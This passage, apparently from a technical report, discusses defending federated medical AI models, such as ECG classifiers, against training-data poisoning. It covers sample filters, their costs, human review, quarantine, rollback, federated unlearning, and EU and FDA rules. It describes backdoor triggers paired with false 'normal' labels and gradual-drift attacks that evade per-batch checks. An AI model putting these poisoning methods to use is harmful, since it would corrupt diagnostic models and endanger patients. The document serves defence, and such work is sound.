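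Early checks are useful because a nurse can still reattach a loose electrode. But a check at the gateway does not protect against someone who edits the record afterwards. The last check should therefore run just before training, on the exact files the training program will read. The filter can compute a hash of each accepted recording together with its label, and the training program can reject any file whose hash has changed.

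The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) also recommends separate environments for training, testing and deployment, which would limit who can access these files. The council is a US industry body of almost 500 health care organisations, and its guide is voluntary.

### The load on the network and the device

A client running a clustering filter sends very little data for it. Ten centroids of 512 numbers, at four bytes per number, take $10 \times 512 \times 4 = 20{,}480$ bytes, or about 20 kilobytes. An update to a standard ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters takes about 47 megabytes, roughly 2,300 times as much, and the client sends one in every round it joins. If the client also reports which cluster each of its 22,400 recordings belongs to, at one byte each, that adds 22 kilobytes.

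ResNet-18 produces the 512 numbers just before its final answer. The filter by Chen and colleagues uses features from an early layer, which can contain many more numbers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-18's first group of layers produces 64 maps of 56 by 56 points, or 200,704 numbers. Unless the client compressed them first, ten centroids of that length would take 8 megabytes, which is still only a sixth of one update.

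Extracting the features takes far more computation than clustering them. ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for one such image, so 22,400 images need about 40 trillion. Twenty passes of k-means over the resulting features need about 2.3 billion. Training also works backwards through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so filtering once takes about a third as much computation as one training pass over the data. A loss filter that runs in every round could add a third to the client's work if the client makes one training pass per round.

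A gateway that performs 10 billion multiplications per second would need about 67 minutes to filter the 22,400 images. A phone of the same speed would need 90 seconds for 500 images and, at 3 watts, would use about half a percent of a 15 watt-hour battery. These estimates rest on assumed speeds, and a small ECG model would need far less. No one seems to have published measurements of the energy a sample filter uses on a wearable or gateway. TW-Fed's timings on a Raspberry Pi are encouraging, but they cover masking and summarising updates, not filtering samples.

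A filter can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Tamang computed spectral signatures from 8,192 feature values per image, with about 5,000 images in each class. At four bytes per value, the table for one class takes 164 megabytes, and the calculation also needs working space. The usual routine reliably ran out of memory on Tamang's Windows computer even though plenty was free, so Tamang had to switch to another. A phone could easily fail the same way, so a filter for small devices should compress the features before comparing them.

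### Filtering again as data arrives

Reasons to run the filter again include new recordings, a corrected diagnosis, a new version of the shared model, and a change to the filter's own limits. Recordings that passed once may need a second check, because a trigger may stand out only after the model has learned it. A daily batch may contain too few cases of a rare diagnosis to cluster, so the filter should compare new recordings with those it has already accepted.

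A filter that compares each batch only with the previous one can miss a gradual attack. If it accepts a weekly batch whose average heart rate is within 3 beats per minute of the previous week's, an attacker who raises the average by 2 each week can move it from 75 to 95 in ten weeks without triggering an alarm. Comparing each batch with the original 75 would catch the change in the second week, but it would also raise alarms when the hospital opens a children's ward. It seems safest to use both comparisons and have a person explain any lasting shift.

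The model can also contaminate its own training data. If a busy doctor accepts the model's proposed label of "normal" and that label is added to the training set, the model is in effect trained on its own output. Later training then reinforces any error that the doctor missed. Hospitals can reduce this risk by recording whether a person or a program first proposed each label.

### Who reviews the flagged recordings

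If a filter flags 5% of 22,400 recordings, someone has 1,120 to review, which takes almost 19 hours at one minute each. Later batches would take less time, since 300 new recordings a week would produce about 15 flags. Even a clean dataset can produce many flags. In the two runs where Tamang's filter raised false alarms on unpoisoned photographs, reviewing the flagged images at the same speed would have taken 29 and 25 hours.

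Different flags need different reviewers. A clinical engineer can recognise a failing sensor, but a cardiologist should review a disputed diagnosis. The security team should look for patterns across recordings, such as 40 changed labels that all came from one account. Nobody should review labels that they entered themselves, since the attacker may be an insider.

A cardiologist who rereads the ECG will probably notice atrial fibrillation labelled "normal", whether or not the recording also contains a trigger, but would probably miss a poisoned recording whose label is correct. Reviewers therefore need to see why the filter flagged a recording, and software should compare the flagged recordings for a shared pattern.

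Reviewers should spend some of their time on recordings the filter accepted. If a cardiologist rereads a random 300 of them and finds no false labels, up to about 1% of the accepted recordings could still be mislabelled. That would be more than 200 at this hospital, so a clean sample is weak evidence against a small, targeted attack.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds oversee AI through an existing committee, such as the one for quality and patient safety, and that those with 500 or more set up a dedicated AI committee. Under its guidance, the committee reviews retraining and other material updates, while staff can approve routine patches. A committee that meets monthly cannot approve every training round, but it can approve each version that goes into clinical use if the hospital keeps the model in training separate from the one doctors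 rely on.

### Deletion, quarantine, relabelling and repair

| Action | Effect on the training set | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The recording leaves permanently | Unreadable files and exact duplicates | Nobody can reverse a mistake |
| Quarantine | The recording stays out until someone reviews it | Most flagged recordings | Unreviewed rare cases stay out for months |
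| Relabelling | The recording stays, with a new label | Errors that a clinician has confirmed | A wrong correction adds a false label |
| Repair | The recording stays, with a corrected signal or timestamp | Faults with a known cause, such as a wrong clock | The correction may remove real information |

Quarantine is the best default because it protects the next training round without requiring an immediate decision. Relabelling can do more good than removal, even against a backdoor. If a recording of atrial fibrillation contains a trigger and the false label "normal", correcting the label helps counter the backdoor because the model then learns that the condition can be present along with the trigger.

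Repairing data needs more caution. Suppose a glucose sensor reads 5.0 millimoles per litre, drops out for an hour, and then reads 5.2. A program that fills the gap with 5.1 may hide a dangerous fall to 2.9. Marking the hour as missing is more accurate and does little harm to a model that can handle missing values.

None of these actions should alter the patient's medical record. The filter assesses whether a recording is useful for training a model, but a doctor needs to know what happened to the patient. A recording too noisy for training may still show the one run of fast beats that explains why the patient fainted. Even a false entry should stay, because a doctor may have prescribed a drug based on it, and an investigator needs to see what that doctor saw.

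The simplest safeguard is to give the filter a list of the recordings available for training and let it change only that list. If a reviewer finds a real error in the medical record, staff should correct it through the hospital's normal procedure, which keeps the original entry and the date of the change. They should also tell the doctors who treat the patient.

Hospitals have a reason to keep the training copy as well. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises them to retain the training data of clinical models for at least as long as patients can sue for malpractice, or for the FDA's required period if that is longer. A hospital that deleted every flagged sample could not show later what its filter had removed.

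### When poison turns up after training

Protecting patients comes first. The council's guide recommends taking the compromised model out of clinical use, switching to a manual procedure, and saving the model, its settings and its logs before anyone tries to repair it. Staff then work out which patients the model affected, which decisions relied on it and over what period. In a federation, every hospital that uses the shared model has to do this, including those whose data was clean.

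The quickest repair is to return to an earlier version of the model. A ResNet-18 takes 47 megabytes, so saving a copy after each of 300 rounds would take only 14 gigabytes. Choosing the version is harder. If investigators know the trigger, they can add it to test recordings and measure the attack success rate of each saved version. Rates of 5%, 6%, 31% and 88% at rounds 100, 120, 140 and 160 would show that the backdoor took hold between rounds 120 and 140. But poisoned updates could have begun earlier without a visible effect, so a log of when someone altered the records is better evidence.

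If detection takes many months, as Abtahi and colleagues estimated, backups from the last few weeks may all be poisoned. An older version also lacks what the model has since learned from clean data, so it may perform worse for patients with newer devices.

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data removes its influence entirely if investigators have found all of it. Even an incomplete clean-up can work, as Tran and colleagues found when their filter missed some poisoned images. In a federation, though, every client has to repeat its share of the training, and some may have left or no longer hold the same records.

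An option that takes less computation is to continue training the current model on clean data. This worked against label flipping in experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, but it is less reliable against a backdoor.

### Federated unlearning

Federated unlearning tries to turn the current model into the one that training would have produced without a certain client or certain records, at a lower cost than retraining. The most direct method requires the server to have saved every client's updates. It subtracts the contributions of the poisoned client $k$ from the final model $w_T$:

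$$w' = w_T - \sum_{t} \frac{n_k}{n_t}\, u_t^{k}$$

where $u_t^k$ is the update that client $k$ sent in round $t$.

Subtracting a poisoned client's updates doesn't give the same result as retraining without that client, because the other clients computed their updates from a model that the poison had already changed. Suppose two hospitals of equal size train a single parameter that starts at 0. The best fit to the clean hospital's data is 10, the best fit to the poisoned hospital's data is −10, and local training moves the parameter halfway to the local best fit. The hospitals send updates of +5 and −5, which average to 0, so the parameter stays at 0 and every round is the same. Each poisoned update contributes −2.5 to the average, so subtracting ten rounds of them moves the parameter to 25. Retraining for ten rounds with the clean hospital alone would have given 9.99. Subtraction overshoots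 because it leaves in the model all the clean hospital's updates, including the part that was offsetting the poison.

A backdoor can be easier to subtract because honest clients' updates barely counteract it, so few opposing changes are left in the model. In real networks, however, the parameters that respond to the trigger are not separate from the rest, so subtraction is likely to damage the diagnosis of ordinary patients. The server then has to repair the model with further training on clean data.

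Subtraction also requires the server to hold individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Like excluding a client during training, subtraction discards what the model learned from that client's good recordings.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that completely removing one patient's influence from a trained model is technically difficult and may be infeasible. This is an expert judgement about deletion requests, not a measurement, and weakening a backdoor requires less than erasing every trace of a record. Still, a low attack success rate after unlearning is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because it covers only the triggers investigators know about, and further training could strengthen what remains. A convincing test would compare the unlearned model with a fully retrained one, on the same triggers and for each diagnosis. Until a hospital has such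 a comparison, unlearning is better used as a stopgap during retraining.

### The EU AI Act

Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this applies when an outside body must assess the device, while some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt. An intrusion detector for a hospital network is not normally a medical device, so it would not count as high-risk under this rule.

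The main provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they perform. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate the training data. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

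A client-side filter would be one way to meet these duties, but Article 15 doesn't require one, and a manufacturer could argue that access controls and update screening are enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. One practical difficulty in a federation is that the manufacturer is responsible for data it cannot see and may depend on each hospital to run the filter and keep the evidence.

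Article 10, on data governance, comes closer to requiring sanitisation. It requires data governance to cover preparation steps such as cleaning, and training data to be as free of errors as possible. It does not require a search for poisoned records or limit how many good records a filter may remove.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed in the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone the date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems is now December 2, 2027. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the enacted law fixes both dates, whether or not technical standards are ready. Manufacturers can show compliance through the existing medical device assessment.

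The dates are more settled than the requirements. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission is to have the power to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them.

### FDA requirements and model changes

In the United States, the binding rule for connected devices is Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software, the section has required continuous monitoring for vulnerabilities, a process for disclosing them, timely patches and a list of each device's software components since March 2023. These measures would help against a flaw like the one in the Contec monitor, but a list of software components does not describe the training data.

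FDA's final guidance from February 2026, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, gives recommendations on device design, labelling and applications to market a device. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* lists authentication, event logging and recovery among the recommended controls. All three make poisoning harder to carry out or easier to trace, but they do not test whether a record is true.

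The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the risks that manufacturers of connected devices should address in their applications, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the draft defines poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data, which excludes faulty sensors and honest labelling mistakes. The security company Blue Goat Cyber stresses that the draft's proposals are not current requirements.

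Retraining changes a device that the FDA has already reviewed. A manufacturer can submit an optional predetermined change control plan, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will validate them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking a new review each time. *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* dates the final guidance on these plans to December 4, 2024.

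A federation that expects to retrain regularly has good reason to want an authorised plan for model updates, and to describe the filter in it. A plan that covers only new data may not cover a stricter filter, which changes the training data and could make the model worse for some patients. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to ask vendors whether an authorised plan exists and what it allows.

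### Sector guidance

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (November 2025) contains one-page outlines of guidance that the council planned to publish in 2026. The page on medical devices lists data poisoning among the threats to address. The page on cyber operations calls for response procedures for model poisoning and data corruption, and for "secure, verifiable model backups". The previews impose no duties and don't mention data sanitisation.

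The council's guide of May 2026 goes further on data quality, stating that "automated profiling and human review must identify anomalies", which nearly describes a filter followed by a reviewer. It also calls for a record of every step from the original source to the model's output. The council uses "must" for baseline requirements and asks organisations that adopt the guide to turn them into internal rules, but no hospital has to adopt it. Suppliers may be the weak point. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that health care organisations often cannot see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors and open-source software.

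For federated learning, the May guide recommends formal agreements that cover each party's data duties, liability for model failures and the right to withdraw. It also recommends testing the shared model on each hospital's own patients, which could reveal damage that does not show in an average score. For patient information, it calls for differential privacy or secure aggregation, but it does not discuss how either affects the detection of poisoning. A federation that chooses secure aggregation will depend more on the filters at its hospitals.
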